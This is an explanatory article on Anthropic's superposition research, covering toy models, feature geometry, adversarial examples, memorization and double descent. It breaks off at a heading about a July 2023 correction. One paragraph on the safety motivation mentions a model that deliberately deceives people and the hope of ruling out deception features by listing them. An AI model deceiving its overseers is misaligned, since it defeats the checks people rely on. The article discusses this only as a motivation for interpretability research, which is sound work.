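# Anthropic's superposition research, September 2022 to May 2023

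## What superposition is, and how it differs from composition

Superposition is the hypothesis that a layer of a neural network can represent more properties of its input than it has neurons, because each property corresponds to a pattern across many neurons and the patterns overlap. Neurons are the simple units that make up each layer, and each one turns the numbers from the layer before into a single number. Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, has an interpretability team, which tries to work out what a trained network computes by looking inside it. The team published four pieces on superposition between September 2022 and May 2023. This work led to a method for separating the overlapping patterns, which Bricken, Templeton and colleagues applied to a small language model in *Towards Monosemanticity* (2023).

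The research began with a problem: single neurons often make no sense on their own. InceptionV1, an image classifier from Google, has a neuron that responds to cat faces, the fronts of cars and cat legs. *Zoom In*, a 2020 essay by Chris Olah and colleagues, rules out a subtle feature shared by cats and cars, because artificial images that excite the neuron show recognisable whiskers, furry legs and shiny bonnets. Researchers call such a neuron polysemantic, and a neuron that responds to one thing monosemantic. Polysemantic neurons make a network's wiring very hard to follow. If a neuron with five meanings feeds another neuron with five meanings, the single weight between them stands for 25 possible connections.

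Polysemantic neurons are common in language models. Lawrence Chan's 2024 essay *Superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity* cites Geva and colleagues, who found that neurons in a small language model fired on an average of 3.6 identifiable patterns each. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), by Elhage, Hume and colleagues, reports that neurons that respond to only one feature seem to be rare in large language models.

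### The terms

A feature is a property of the input that a network represents, such as "red" or "Arabic script". The team never settled on a stricter definition. Elhage and colleagues consider calling any function of the input a feature, but that would include mixtures like "cat plus car". They also consider limiting the word to concepts that people understand, but that would exclude anything a network has found that people haven't. They write with a third definition in mind, in which a feature is a property that a large enough network would reliably represent with its own neuron. They admit that this definition is slightly circular and don't insist on it.

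The team assumes that each feature has a direction, which is a fixed pattern of values across a layer's neurons. If feature 1 is active with strength x₁ and feature 2 with strength x₂, the layer's activity is x₁W₁ + x₂W₂, where W₁ and W₂ are the two directions. The best-known evidence comes from word embeddings, the vectors that stand for words in language models. Subtracting the vector for "man" from the vector for "king" and adding the vector for "woman" gives a result near the vector for "queen".

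Most features are absent from most inputs. A feature's sparsity, S, is the probability that it is zero on a given input. This probability can be very high. Elhage and colleagues point out that language models contain information about people as little known as the paper's own authors, who presumably appear less than once in a million tokens (the word fragments a model reads).

Whether it makes sense to look at single neurons depends on the layer. Suppose we rotate a layer's activity vector and build the reverse rotation into the weights that come after. If the network still computes the same function, the layer's individual coordinates were arbitrary. An activation function breaks that symmetry because it acts on each coordinate separately, which makes features more likely to line up with coordinates. A layer whose coordinates are special in this or a similar way has a privileged basis.

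Superposition means storing more features in a layer than it has dimensions. A space of m dimensions has room for only m directions at right angles to one another, but the number of directions that are *almost* at right angles grows exponentially with m. Using these directions causes interference, meaning that when one feature is active, features with overlapping directions look slightly active too. Sparsity limits interference because features that are rarely active rarely interfere with each other, and a nonlinear step can remove the small amount that remains.

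The smallest example has two features and one dimension, which stores the first feature as a positive number and the second as a negative one. A ReLU, the function that replaces negative values with zero, recovers the first feature, and a ReLU on the flipped sign recovers the second. Errors arise only when both features are active. As the features grow sparser, the error's share of their variance approaches zero, whereas any purely linear readout leaves at least half of each feature's variance unexplained. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, therefore includes the readout in its definition: features are in superposition if their directions overlap and one decoder of a stated kind can still recover each of them to a stated accuracy.

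### Where the idea came from, and why the team wanted to solve it

Elhage and colleagues trace the hypothesis to Arora and colleagues, who suggested that the vector of a word with several senses is a superposition of one vector per sense. *Zoom In* applied the name to image models. One layer of InceptionV1 has a clean car detector, and the next layer spreads the car feature over neurons that mainly detect dogs. This works as long as cars and dogs do not appear together.

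The team studied superposition because of its bearing on safety. Testing a model on examples cannot show that it will never deliberately deceive people. A complete list of the model's features might help, because one could check every entry. Elhage and colleagues expect such a list to include deception, since a model that represents the world has to represent deceit. They hope to show that no feature for deceptive behaviour takes part in certain specified mechanisms. In a layer with a privileged basis and no superposition, listing the features would be as easy as listing the neurons, but with superposition nobody knows when the list is complete. In *Interpretability Dreams*, a note on the team's long-term aims, Olah (2023) calls the plan "vague" and "highly speculative".

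The four pieces ask different questions and rest on different kinds of evidence:

- September 14, 2022: Elhage and colleagues, in *Toy Models of Superposition*, ask whether and when networks store more features than they have dimensions. They train small networks on synthetic data.
- January 5, 2023: Henighan, Carter and colleagues (2023), in *Superposition, Memorization, and Double Descent*, ask how memorising training examples relates to superposition. They train the same toy networks on limited amounts of synthetic data.
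- March 16, 2023: Elhage, Lasenby and Olah (2023), in *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream*, ask why some coordinates stand out in the residual stream, the vector that each layer of a transformer reads from and adds to. They experiment on trained transformers, the kind of network behind current language models.
- May 4, 2023: Olah (2023), in *Distributed Representations*, asks how superposition relates to an older idea in neuroscience. The piece is conceptual and has no experiments.

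The last of these is the best place to begin because it clarifies what the word covers. Olah calls it an informal note, doesn't claim it is new, and thinks it quite possible that neuroscientists made the same distinction long before.

### Thorpe's coloured shapes

Neuroscientists call a representation distributed when many neurons together represent each thing, and local when each thing has its own neuron. In 1989, the neuroscientist Simon Thorpe illustrated the range between the two with coloured shapes, and Olah borrows his example. It has four colours and four shapes, which make 16 possible objects, and neurons that are either on or off.

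A local code has 16 neurons, one for each object. It is extremely flexible, though it looks wasteful. A neuron in the next layer, which adds up weighted inputs and fires above a threshold, can respond to any set of objects, such as black circles and white triangles but not black triangles or white circles. The code can also represent several objects at once, since each has its own neuron. But it has no feature for "red". A linear probe (a weighted sum that a researcher fits to detect some property) would still easily detect red by adding up the neurons for the four red objects. Olah uses this case to warn that a successful probe does not prove that the network has the feature.

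A compositional code for four colours and four shapes has 8 neurons, one for each colour and one for each shape, so a red square activates two of them. "Red" is a feature in this code, so whatever a later layer learns about red applies to red things of every shape. A later neuron can select a colour, a shape or a single combination, but it can't select only black circles and white triangles. For both to exceed its threshold, the weights for black, circle, white and triangle must add up to more than twice the threshold. Black triangles and white circles use the same four weights, so at least one of them must also exceed the threshold. When several objects are present at once, the code can show which colours and shapes are present, but not always which belong together.

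A dense code needs only 4 neurons to represent 16 objects, because four on-off neurons have 2⁴ = 16 states. Every state stands for an object, including the one in which all the neurons are off. A later neuron that applies a threshold to a weighted sum of these four binary inputs can pick out only 1,882 of the 65,536 possible sets of objects. In general, most sets of objects that share a colour or shape are not among them. The code also can't represent two objects at once. If one object switches on only the first neuron and another only the second, the two together produce the pattern of a third object.

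Olah argues that the codes with 16, 8 and 4 neurons differ in two separate ways, although ordering them by number of neurons makes them look like steps along one scale from local to distributed. Going from 16 neurons to 8 changes the features from whole objects to colours and shapes that combine, which he calls composition. Going from 8 to 4 changes the features back to whole objects and makes their patterns overlap, which is superposition.

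He also mentions a third sense of "distributed", but only to set it aside. Suppose that a layer of two neurons represents red by the direction (1, 1) and square by (1, −1). Both neurons respond to both features, so both are polysemantic. But the directions are at right angles, a weighted sum recovers each feature perfectly, and there are no more features than dimensions. The layer is a rotated version of one with a red neuron and a square neuron. This sense is geometrically trivial, but it means that polysemantic neurons alone do not prove superposition. This is why Shi and colleagues define superposition by feature directions instead of neurons.

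### Why composition and superposition compete

Writers on neural networks have sometimes said that distributed representations both generalise to new combinations and hold more items than there are neurons. In Olah's account, the first advantage comes from composition and the second from superposition, and a network can gain more of one only by giving up some of the other.

A layer of m on-off neurons has 2ᵐ states (Olah writes exp(m), since only the exponential growth matters). If n features can each be present or absent regardless of the others, they have 2ⁿ combinations, and each combination needs its own state, so n can be at most m. If only one item is ever present at a time, n items need only n states, so the layer can represent up to 2ᵐ items, although reading them back then takes a nonlinear step. For example, 20 neurons can represent 20 features that combine freely, or 1,048,576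 items that never occur together.

Real features fall between these extremes. They combine, but only a few at a time, and many combinations practically never occur. The states that those combinations would have used are free for other features. If at most three features are ever active together, the same count allows 184 features in the 20 neurons. This is an upper limit on storage, not a measure of how easily a later layer could read the features back. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) describes the same middle ground as a chain of inequalities: far fewer active features than neurons, far fewer neurons than features, and far fewer features than patterns of active features. Thorpe's remaining code is a small example. Neurons A and B together stand for green, and D and E together stand for square, so colours share neurons with other colours and shapes with other shapes,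 while a colour and a shape can still combine.

How many features sparsity lets a model represent depends on whether the number active at once stays fixed as features are added. If it does, Olah writes in his note, the number of features can grow exponentially with the number of neurons. This is a best case. Elhage and colleagues had already analyzed the case in which each feature has a fixed chance of being active. Adding features then also adds active ones, and the number that fits grows at most in proportion to the number of neurons, by a factor that rises with sparsity. The number of neurons needed also depends on how the features are recovered. According to Shi and colleagues, a single linear map that recovers every combination of k active features needs a width that grows almost as fast as k², while methods that search for the sparsest explanation can work with a width proportional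 to k, up to a logarithmic factor.

Olah was right not to claim novelty. *Distributed Representations* (Hinton, McClelland and Rumelhart, 1986), a chapter with the same title as his note, reaches the same condition, sparsity, by considering how neurons can represent a dot's position. If each neuron responds to a large zone that overlaps with many others, the set of active neurons locates the dot more precisely than it would with small, separate zones. For features with six parameters, doubling the radius of the zones multiplies the accuracy by 32. But this works only while the dots are sparse, because when they are crowded together, the same activity fits many different arrangements.

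### Which colour goes with which shape

The compositional code can become ambiguous when a scene contains two objects. A red circle and a blue square activate the neurons for red, blue, circle and square, but so do a red square and a blue circle, so the code can't distinguish the two scenes. This is the binding problem, which Hinton and colleagues had already demonstrated with two dots whose horizontal and vertical positions were represented by separate groups of neurons. The local code avoids the problem by having a neuron for every combination. This is practical with four colours and four shapes, but with a hundred of each it takes 10,000 neurons instead of 200.

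Overlapping the directions does not help by itself, since features add up to the same sum in any order. Elhage and colleagues say in a footnote that their work does not address the question and treats such a scene as four features occurring together. The team's notion of composition therefore covers sets of features but not the relations between them.

Wattenberg and Viégas (2024) make this objection in *Relational Composition in Neural Networks*. Martin Wattenberg was also one of the main contributors to the toy-model paper. In their example, a duck on top of a capybara has the same sum of features as a capybara on top of a duck. They also collect possible remedies. One is to multiply each object's vector by its own fixed matrix before adding, so that the layer stores Ax + By, where x describes the first object and y the second. If A and B are random rotations, "red" in the first slot and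 "red" in the second have nearly perpendicular directions, and a later layer can read each separately. The layer then has to hold twice as many directions, so the binding uses up some of the capacity that superposition provides. Transformers have another option, since they keep a separate vector for each token and can spread the information about a relation over several of them.

If networks work this way, a complete list of features becomes harder to interpret. A search for directions would return "red" twice, once for each slot, and nothing would mark the two as the same concept. Wattenberg and Viégas call these echo features and leave open whether real networks contain them. The objection does little to weaken superposition as an account of storage, but it is a bigger problem for the safety plan, because many of the behaviours one would want to rule out are relations, such as who deceives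 whom and about what.

### Features with more than one dimension

The other objection is to the assumption that a feature is a single direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues found that language models arrange the days of the week in a circle, and the months likewise. A circle suits calendar arithmetic because days and months repeat. The models also use the circle to do this arithmetic, since their answers changed as predicted when the researchers moved their internal states along it. In these experiments, on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B, the circle as a whole appeared to be the basic unit of the computation.

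Olah concedes part of the point in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024), where he writes that the definition in the toy-model paper combined two claims. The first is that features are one-dimensional. The second is that they behave linearly, so that features add up and a stronger feature is a longer vector. Only the second matters much to him. A circle can satisfy it, with each point marking its own direction. He adds that in the toy-model paper the team promised an appendix on many-dimensional features but never published it.

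Most later work takes this view. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* accepts that some interpretable features have a richer geometry than one direction. It cites studies from 2025 and 2026 in which sparse coding, the search for a few directions that add up to each activity vector, still uncovers the local structure of these features. Sparse coding can therefore still help find such features, but counting them is harder. A circle representing the days of the week contains infinitely many directions, none of them privileged, so it is not obvious whether to count it as one feature or as seven that often occur together. Olah suggests testing for continuity. If a model places "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is evidence for treating the week as one feature.

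## Toy networks that store more features than dimensions

Nobody has a list of the true features of a real model, so nobody can compare their number with the model's dimensions. Elhage and colleagues instead generated synthetic data from features they had invented. They trained very small networks to compress the data through a narrow layer and reconstruct it, then used the weights to identify which features the networks had kept and in which directions.

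### The data and the two networks

Each input is a list of n numbers, and each number is one feature. A feature is zero with probability S and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. In most experiments, all features share the same S and vary independently. Each feature also has an importance, Iᵢ, because real features differ in how much they help with a task. For example, a floppy-ear detector is very useful to a network that tells dog breeds apart.

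The network multiplies the input x by a matrix W, which gives a shorter list of m numbers, h = Wx. Column i of W is the direction of feature i. To rebuild the input, the network multiplies h by Wᵀ, the transpose of W, and adds a bias b, a constant for each output. The linear model's output is therefore x′ = WᵀWx + b. The ReLU output model then applies a ReLU, which gives x′ = ReLU(WᵀWx + b). Training minimises the squared errors weighted by importance, Σ Iᵢ(xᵢ − x′ᵢ)², over all inputs.

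The first experiment used 20 features and 5 dimensions, with each feature 30% less important than the one before. The linear model always kept the five most important features, at right angles to one another, and dropped the other fifteen. The ReLU model did the same when every feature was always active. As the features became sparser, it stored more than five, putting the less important ones in superposition first, and at high sparsity all the features it stored were in superposition. A smaller network with five features and two dimensions kept only two features when all of them were always active. At 80% sparsity it kept four, arranged in two pairs with the features in each pair pointing in opposite directions, and at 90% it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon.

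### Why only the ReLU model does this

For the linear model, Elhage and colleagues adapt a result by Saxe and colleagues, which gives the loss roughly this form:

Σᵢ Iᵢ(1 − |Wᵢ|²)² + Σᵢ≠ⱼ Iⱼ(Wᵢ·Wⱼ)²

The first sum shrinks as the network represents more features at full length. The second sum penalises every overlap between two directions, positive or negative. In a linear model, the gain from an extra feature never outweighs the penalty for the overlap it causes.

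The ReLU changes the second sum. If features are very sparse, most nonempty inputs contain just one active feature. If feature i is active with value 1, the error it causes on output j is Iⱼ ReLU(Wᵢ·Wⱼ + bⱼ)². When the two directions point away from each other, Wᵢ·Wⱼ is negative and the ReLU turns it into zero, which is the correct output. Negative interference therefore causes no error while only one feature is active. A slightly negative bias removes small positive interference as well, but it also weakens the active feature's own output, and the network compensates with longer vectors Wᵢ.

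### Two features in one dimension

The earlier example, in which two features share one dimension, is simple enough to work out by hand. The first feature has importance 1 and the second has importance I. Each is active with probability p (the density, 1 − S), and the bias is zero.

If the network drops the second feature, it makes an error only when that feature is active. The square of a random number between 0 and 1 averages 1/3, so the average loss is Ip/3.

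If the network stores the two features as opposites, then h = x₁ − x₂, and errors occur only when both are active, which happens with probability p². The larger feature then comes out too small by the value of the smaller one, and the smaller one comes out as zero. Both errors equal the smaller value, whose square averages 1/6, so the expected loss is (1 + I)p²/6.

| Strategy, with I = 0.1 | Cost at p = 0.05 | Cost at p = 0.5 |
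|---|---|---|
| Drop the second feature | 0.0017 | 0.0167 |
| Store the two as opposites | 0.0005 | 0.0458 |

The two losses are equal at p = 2I/(1 + I), which is about 0.18 here. Both change smoothly with p, but the strategy with the lower loss switches at that point, so the best weight for the second feature jumps from 0 to −1. Elhage and colleagues call this a phase change, by analogy with water turning to ice. They made the same kind of comparison and checked it by training ten networks at each of many settings, with the second feature's importance between 0.1 and 10 and the density between 0.01 and 1. The trained networks also switched abruptly between ignoring the second feature, having both features share the dimension, and using the dimension only for the second feature.

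In a comment published with the paper, Tom McGrath of DeepMind solved the expected loss exactly for every pair of weights, again without a bias, and found a strategy missing from this comparison. When both features are dense and important, the best weights are both about 1/√2, so the network stores the sum of the features and gives each output half of it. With I = 1, merging the features this way gives an expected loss of p/3 − p²/4, compared with p²/3 for storing them as opposites, so merging has the lower loss once p exceeds 4/7. McGrath also found that the best weights sometimes change gradually from one arrangement to another, which explains a blurry patch in the team's diagram. The switch between opposites and merging, however, does appear to be abrupt.

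The boundaries also depend on the activation function. Researchers at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, reproduced the diagrams and found that other activation functions gave quite different ones. In Redwood's follow-up, Scherlis and colleagues analysed a variant with a quadratic loss formula. Shi and colleagues explain that sharing in this variant depends on a feature's kurtosis, the average of its fourth power divided by the square of its average second power. Features can share dimensions at the optimum only if this ratio exceeds 3, its value for a bell curve. For a feature with density p that is uniform between −1 and 1 when active, the ratio is 9/(5p), so p must be below 0.6. Sparsity helps in this model because it makes features "spiky", and a dense feature with the same kurtosis would work equally well.

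### Pairs, triangles and pentagons

With many equal features, the same trade-off produces geometry. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, and measured what fraction of a dimension each feature had to itself:

Dᵢ = |Wᵢ|² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is Wᵢ scaled to length 1. The numerator is close to 1 for a feature that the network represents, and the denominator adds up how strongly all features, including i itself, project onto its direction. In a triangle, each direction has an overlap of −1/2 with the other two, so D = 1/(1 + 1/4 + 1/4) = 2/3. One might expect D to vary smoothly with sparsity, but the values clustered at a few fractions, each of which belongs to a shape:

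| Shape | Features | Dimensions | D |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Opposite pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

Several of these shapes solve the Thomson problem, the problem of finding how electrons that repel each other settle on a sphere. This is because, if all the stored features have length 1 and the bias is zero, minimising interference also means spreading points over a sphere. The networks divided their 30 dimensions into small blocks at right angles to each other, with one shape in each block, so each feature interfered with only a few others. Scherlis and colleagues later proved that the values of D cannot add up to more than m, which justifies reading D as a share of a fixed total.

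When features differ, the shapes deform gradually and then change abruptly. In a pentagon, making one feature sparser moves its neighbours towards it. Once it is about 2.5 times sparser than the others, the network stops representing it and rearranges the remaining four into two opposite pairs.

The team suspected from the start that this was "too elegant to be true" of networks in general. Tom Henighan and Chris Olah gave more reason for caution in a note in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates — May 2023* (2023), reporting that in some settings the clean shapes appear only if training runs for longer or more features compete for each dimension. They could not explain why features the network ends up dropping should affect the arrangement of those it keeps. They suggested that the dropped features might add noise, or that the network might still represent them very faintly.

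### Features that occur together

Real features are rarely independent. Fur, ears and eyes, for example, tend to appear in the same pictures. Elhage and colleagues imitated this by making some features always active together. The networks placed these features at right angles if there was room. With 20 features in two correlated sets and 10 dimensions, the ten features within each set had nearly no interference with one another. With less room, the networks placed correlated features side by side, and with less still they merged them into one direction representing their sum. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions, where their interference does no harm.

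In *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry*, Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues (2026) trained the same ReLU network on real text. Each input recorded which of 10,000 common words appeared in a passage from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. Words with related meanings formed clusters, and the twelve months formed a circle, like the circles Engels and colleagues had found in language models. Neither arrangement minimises overlap.

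Interference can help when features are correlated. "December" often occurs near "Christmas", so an overlap between their directions makes "Christmas" easier to reconstruct. If a passage mentions all the months, their effects on "Christmas" nearly cancel. In an extreme case, the network could barely reconstruct "Beatles" when it was the only word present, but it explained more than half of the word's variance in real passages, where related words also appeared. The ReLU still suppressed "Beatles" in similar passages that didn't contain the word.

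How much a network exploits correlations between features depends on its size and training. The clusters were clear with 200 dimensions and weaker with 800, but they returned when Prieto and colleagues added weight decay, a penalty on large weights. A network that filters out interference needs a direction of about full length for every feature, so its total squared weight grows with the number of features. A network that exploits correlations can work with a total of about m. *Spectral Superposition* (2026) similarly distinguishes incidental interference from structural interference, which arises because concepts are related. The pentagons are therefore best read as the solution for independent features, but the finding that features share dimensions doesn't depend on them.

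### Computing with shared neurons

The earlier networks only stored features and read them back. To test whether a network can also compute with features in superposition, Elhage and colleagues trained one to output the absolute value of each input, with inputs now between −1 and 1. The obvious method uses two neurons per feature, since |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x). The network had 40 neurons for 100 features, so this method would work for only 20 of them.

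At densities of 1 and 0.3, each neuron served a single feature. At 0.1 a few neurons served several, and at 0.001 all of them were highly polysemantic. At intermediate densities, the same layer contained both monosemantic and polysemantic neurons, and the neurons for the most important features tended to stay monosemantic. The network approximated the function for more features than the obvious method allows.

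The weights showed how some of this worked. Suppose a neuron computes ReLU(2x₁ − ½x₂) and sends half its activity to output 1 and twice its activity to output 2. If only x₂ is active, at −1, the neuron's activity is ½. Output 2 correctly receives 1, and output 1 receives an error of just ¼. If only x₁ is active, at 1, output 1 correctly receives 1, but output 2 receives 4 instead of 0. Concentrating the interference in one place lets the network suppress it. A second neuron pushes output 2 below zero in exactly this situation, and the final ReLU then sets it to 0.

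This experiment shows that such computation is possible for one simple function, which treats every feature separately. It doesn't measure how much the network gains from superposition, because changing the sparsity also changes the task, so the losses aren't comparable. Later theory suggests that computing takes much more room than storing. Shi and colleagues describe a result by Adler and Shavit on families of sparse yes-or-no tasks. A layer can store the answers in a number of dimensions that grows only with the logarithm of the number of answers. A network of fixed depth with m neurons can compute every task in the family only if there are at most about m²/log m answers.

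### Superposition and adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has changed slightly to make a network fail. Superposition offers an obvious way to construct one. Without superposition, the first output depends only on the first feature, with weights like (1, 0, 0, 0). With superposition, the weights are more like (1, ε, −ε, ε), where ε is small, so an attacker can change many other features a little, each in the direction that most damages the first output.

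Elhage and colleagues tested the networks with adversarial attacks that changed the input by up to a tenth of the average input's length. As superposition formed, vulnerability to these attacks more than tripled, and it closely followed the number of features per dimension. Training the networks to resist attacks reduced superposition, but eliminating it required training against attacks of 80% of the input's length. The team was reluctant to say how much of the vulnerability of real networks comes from superposition, since there are good explanations that don't involve it.

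They did suggest that superposition might explain why an attack on one network often works on another. This would require different networks to arrange their features alike, perhaps because they learn from the same correlations. *Adversarial Attacks Leverage Interference Between Features in Superposition* (2025) reports a test of this requirement. Across ten networks with 30 classes and 10 dimensions, the angles between classes had an average correlation of 0.17 when the inputs were uncorrelated, 0.26 with correlated pairs, and 0.88 with global correlations. So small networks, at least, can arrange their features alike if the data are correlated enough.

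### How many features fit

Elhage and colleagues derive a limit from compressed sensing, the mathematics of recovering a long list of mostly zero values from a few measurements. If at most k of n features are active at once, the number of dimensions m needed to recover them is at least on the order of k log(n/k). They apply this to the toy network by turning it into a recovery method that takes the k largest outputs as a guess at which features are active, then solves for their exact values. The limit holds for all such methods, so it holds for this one. The proof assumes that the network recovers every sparse input with a small error and that W meets a technical condition, roughly that it preserves the lengths of sparse vectors.

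Both of the growth rates mentioned earlier follow from this bound. If k is fixed, the limit on n grows exponentially with m because of the logarithm. If each feature has a fixed density p, as in the toy data, the limit grows only in proportion to m, since k is about pn and m must therefore be at least on the order of n × p log(1/p). Lowering the density from 1% to 0.1% multiplies the limit on n by about 6.7. A trained toy network may store far fewer features than this, because one matrix and one ReLU are a much weaker decoder than compressed sensing methods.

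### From toy networks to real ones

Researchers at Redwood, DeepMind and OpenAI, among others, reproduced the basic results with their own code, working from an early draft. The OpenAI researchers, Jeffrey Wu and Dan Mossing, also reproduced plots like the one with the clusters of D. Because the true features were known, it was clear whether the networks stored more features than dimensions.

That advantage is also the main weakness of the design. "Toy Models of Superposition" uses sparse features that outnumber the dimensions, and it rewards the network for reconstructing every one of them. A layer in a language model instead has to help predict the next token, and nobody knows how many features it has or how sparse they are. The experiments show that training can produce superposition under the toy conditions, but they don't show that real models meet those conditions.

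Elhage and colleagues argued that their toy networks are at least consistent with observations of real ones. For example, InceptionV1 has more polysemantic neurons in its later layers, where features are presumably rarer. This is weak support, because polysemantic neurons have other causes. Shi and colleagues cite work by Lecomte and colleagues in which neurons became polysemantic even though every feature could have had its own neuron. Random starting weights had put several features on one neuron, and training left them there.

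In *Superposition Yields Robust Neural Scaling*, Liu, Liu and Gore (2025) used the toy network with features of different frequencies to try to explain why the loss of language models falls so regularly as the models grow. With little superposition, the loss came from the features that the network left out, so how it fell with size depended on how common those features were. With strong superposition, the network represented every feature and the loss came from overlaps between their directions. When many directions share m dimensions, their squared overlaps shrink in proportion to 1/m. The loss shrank at the same rate unless the feature frequencies were very uneven.

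Liu and colleagues then examined four families of language models with about 100 million to 70 billion parameters. They treated each token as a feature and its row in the model's final matrix as that feature's direction. The squared overlaps between directions fell roughly as 1/m. The part of the loss that depends on model size fell as 1/m^0.91, close to the predicted exponent of 1.

This is the closest numerical agreement between the toy network and real models. But tens of thousands of tokens have to overlap in a few thousand dimensions, so the result is only weak evidence about whether the layers in between hold abstract features in superposition. Larger models are also deeper, and explaining the total loss requires assuming that the part due to depth shrinks at a similar rate. Shi and colleagues accept the empirical connection but consider its mechanism unproven.

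## Toy networks that memorize their training data

Elhage and colleagues trained their toy networks on an unlimited supply of synthetic examples, so memorising any one of them had no benefit. Real networks train on finite data, and language models can reproduce some passages word for word. Henighan and colleagues asked how a network might store such passages. A network that devoted one neuron to each passage would soon run out of neurons. Superposition seems much better suited. A feature that represents a single training example is as sparse as possible, and two such features are never active together, so they can't interfere.

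Anthropic already had evidence that memorisation can damage a model's general abilities. In *Scaling Laws and Interpretability of Learning from Repeated Data*, Hernandez, Brown and colleagues (2022) trained language models on text that was 90% unique and 10% copies of a small sample. With about 100 copies of the sample, a model with 800 million parameters did little better than one less than half its size. The repetition most harmed the models' ability to copy text from earlier in the prompt. It also harmed induction heads, the attention heads that find an earlier occurrence of the current token and predict the token that followed it.

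### The setup

Henighan and colleagues reused the ReLU output model but trained it on a fixed set of T examples. The data had 10,000 equally important features with a sparsity of 0.999, so each example contained about ten active features. Most of the networks had two dimensions (m = 2), which let the team plot everything the networks stored.

The team also scaled every input to length 1, because the network memorizes examples most cleanly when they have equal lengths and are at right angles to one another. Sparsity made nearly all pairs of examples perpendicular, since two examples are perpendicular when they share no active features, and two random examples have only about a 1% chance of sharing one (10,000 × 0.001²).

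### Polygons of examples, pentagons of features

With few training examples, the feature directions (the columns of W) were scattered irregularly, but the hidden vectors of the T training examples, hᵢ = WXᵢ, formed a regular polygon with T corners.

A short calculation shows why a polygon works. Suppose the T examples have length 1 and share no active features, and set W = Σⱼ hⱼXⱼᵀ, where the vectors hⱼ point to the corners of a regular polygon of radius r. For input Xᵢ, the hidden vector is hᵢ. Before the bias and the ReLU, the output is a mixture in which each stored example Xⱼ has weight hᵢ·hⱼ. This weight is r² for the correct example and at most r² cos(2π/T) for the others. A negative bias can subtract r² cos(2π/T) from every weight. The ReLU then removes the wrong examples and leaves the correct one with weight r²(1 − cos(2π/T)). The reconstruction is perfect if r makes this weight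 equal to 1.

Two dimensions can therefore hold any number of such examples if the computer has unlimited numerical precision. However, r grows roughly in proportion to T, from 1.2 for five examples to 22.5 for a hundred. In the trained networks, the hidden vectors were longest at around 30 examples, probably because weight decay kept them from growing further.

The dimensionality of an example is defined in the same way as that of a feature, with hᵢ in place of Wᵢ. When the examples form a polygon, each has a dimensionality of m/T, an equal share of the available dimensions. The small networks followed this formula closely.

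With a large training set, the plotted training examples no longer formed a regular pattern. Instead, five features formed a pentagon, and the network largely ignored the other 9,995. Henighan and colleagues call the stored examples "data point features" and the features in the pentagon "generalizing features". They suggest that a network overfits when it uses data point features, though they expect this theory to be too simple.

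The "generalizing" here is very modest. Every input has length 1, so a network that always outputs zeros has a loss of 1. Five of the 10,000 features account for only about 0.05% of that loss.

### The peak in test loss

At dataset sizes between those that produced the polygons and those that produced the pentagon, the networks were hard to interpret. As the dataset grew, their test loss rose and then fell. This is a form of double descent, in which test error falls, rises and then falls again as the model or the dataset grows.

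Schaeffer, Khona and colleagues (2023), in *Double Descent Demystified*, explain the effect using linear regression. If a model has many more parameters than data points, many solutions fit the data exactly, and gradient descent picks the one with the smallest weights, which tends to be smooth. With far fewer parameters than data points, the data constrain every parameter well. Test error peaks when the two numbers are about equal, because the data then usually vary very little in at least one direction, and the model has to estimate a weight for that direction from almost no evidence. Any error the model can't avoid is divided by this small variation, so the weight can be far off, and a test input that varies strongly in the same direction gets a very inaccurate prediction. When Schaeffer and colleagues removed any one of these conditions, the peak disappeared.

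The toy data contain no noise, because the network only has to reproduce its input. Henighan and colleagues attribute the unavoidable error to compressing 10,000 features into two dimensions. Schaeffer and colleagues agree that such an error is sufficient, but they dispute the contrast between data-point features and generalizing ones. A linear regression with more parameters than data points uses similarities between examples to make predictions that often generalize well. Stored examples help little in the toy setting, presumably because a new example has almost nothing in common with them.

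To check that the peak was not specific to networks with two dimensions, the team varied m and T together. They found regions where a larger network had a higher test loss, and regions where a larger dataset led to a higher test loss. In networks with four dimensions, which trained more reliably, the peak grew with longer training and shrank with stronger weight decay, disappearing at 100 times the usual weight decay.

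### Replications and the rule of ten appearances

Adam Jermyn, then an independent researcher, repeated the paper's main experiment and found the same three regimes at different dataset sizes. His networks began to learn generalizing features at 20,000 examples, compared with 5,000 in the paper, and their confusing middle regime began at about 100 examples instead of 700. His test losses in that regime reached 5,000, whereas the paper's peaked at about 1.01. Neither he nor the team could explain the differences. The team was not much concerned, because it cared that the transition existed, not exactly where it occurred.

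Jermyn also asked what determines when a network starts to generalise. The team offered him two hypotheses. The first was that the weight decay penalty for storing more examples eventually becomes too large, but stronger weight decay did not bring the switch forward as this predicts. The second was that each feature must appear several times, in different combinations, before the network can tell the features apart. Jermyn varied the sparsity and found that the switch came once each feature had appeared about ten times. He was cautious about this result because the pattern was less clean in networks with more dimensions.

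In another experiment, Jermyn repeated some of the training examples. A network trained on 30,000 examples, one of which appeared five times, stored that example in place of a fifth feature, alongside the other four. Jermyn explained this by comparing the benefit of storing a feature with that of storing an example. Storing a feature helps with the T(1 − S) training examples that contain it. Storing an example that appears R times helps with its roughly N(1 − S) active features each time, where N is the total number of features. Storing the example is therefore worthwhile once R exceeds roughly T/N. For larger values of T/N, his results fitted a threshold of 0.4 T/N.

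Marius Hobbhahn, then a PhD student at Tübingen, reproduced most of the findings with a tenth as many features, each active ten times as often. He also found double descent with other loss functions and with an extra ReLU in the middle of the network. The effect is therefore not limited to one architecture, although all of these networks were toys.

Olah tried a related measurement on a small network that classifies real handwritten digits. Nobody knows the true features of such a network, so he used the training examples instead and measured how far each one had its own direction. A few had almost 100 times the typical value. These tended to be strange-looking digits, which the network may have memorised as special cases. Hobbhahn reproduced this too. Olah calls the evidence "far from conclusive".

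### The correction of July 2023

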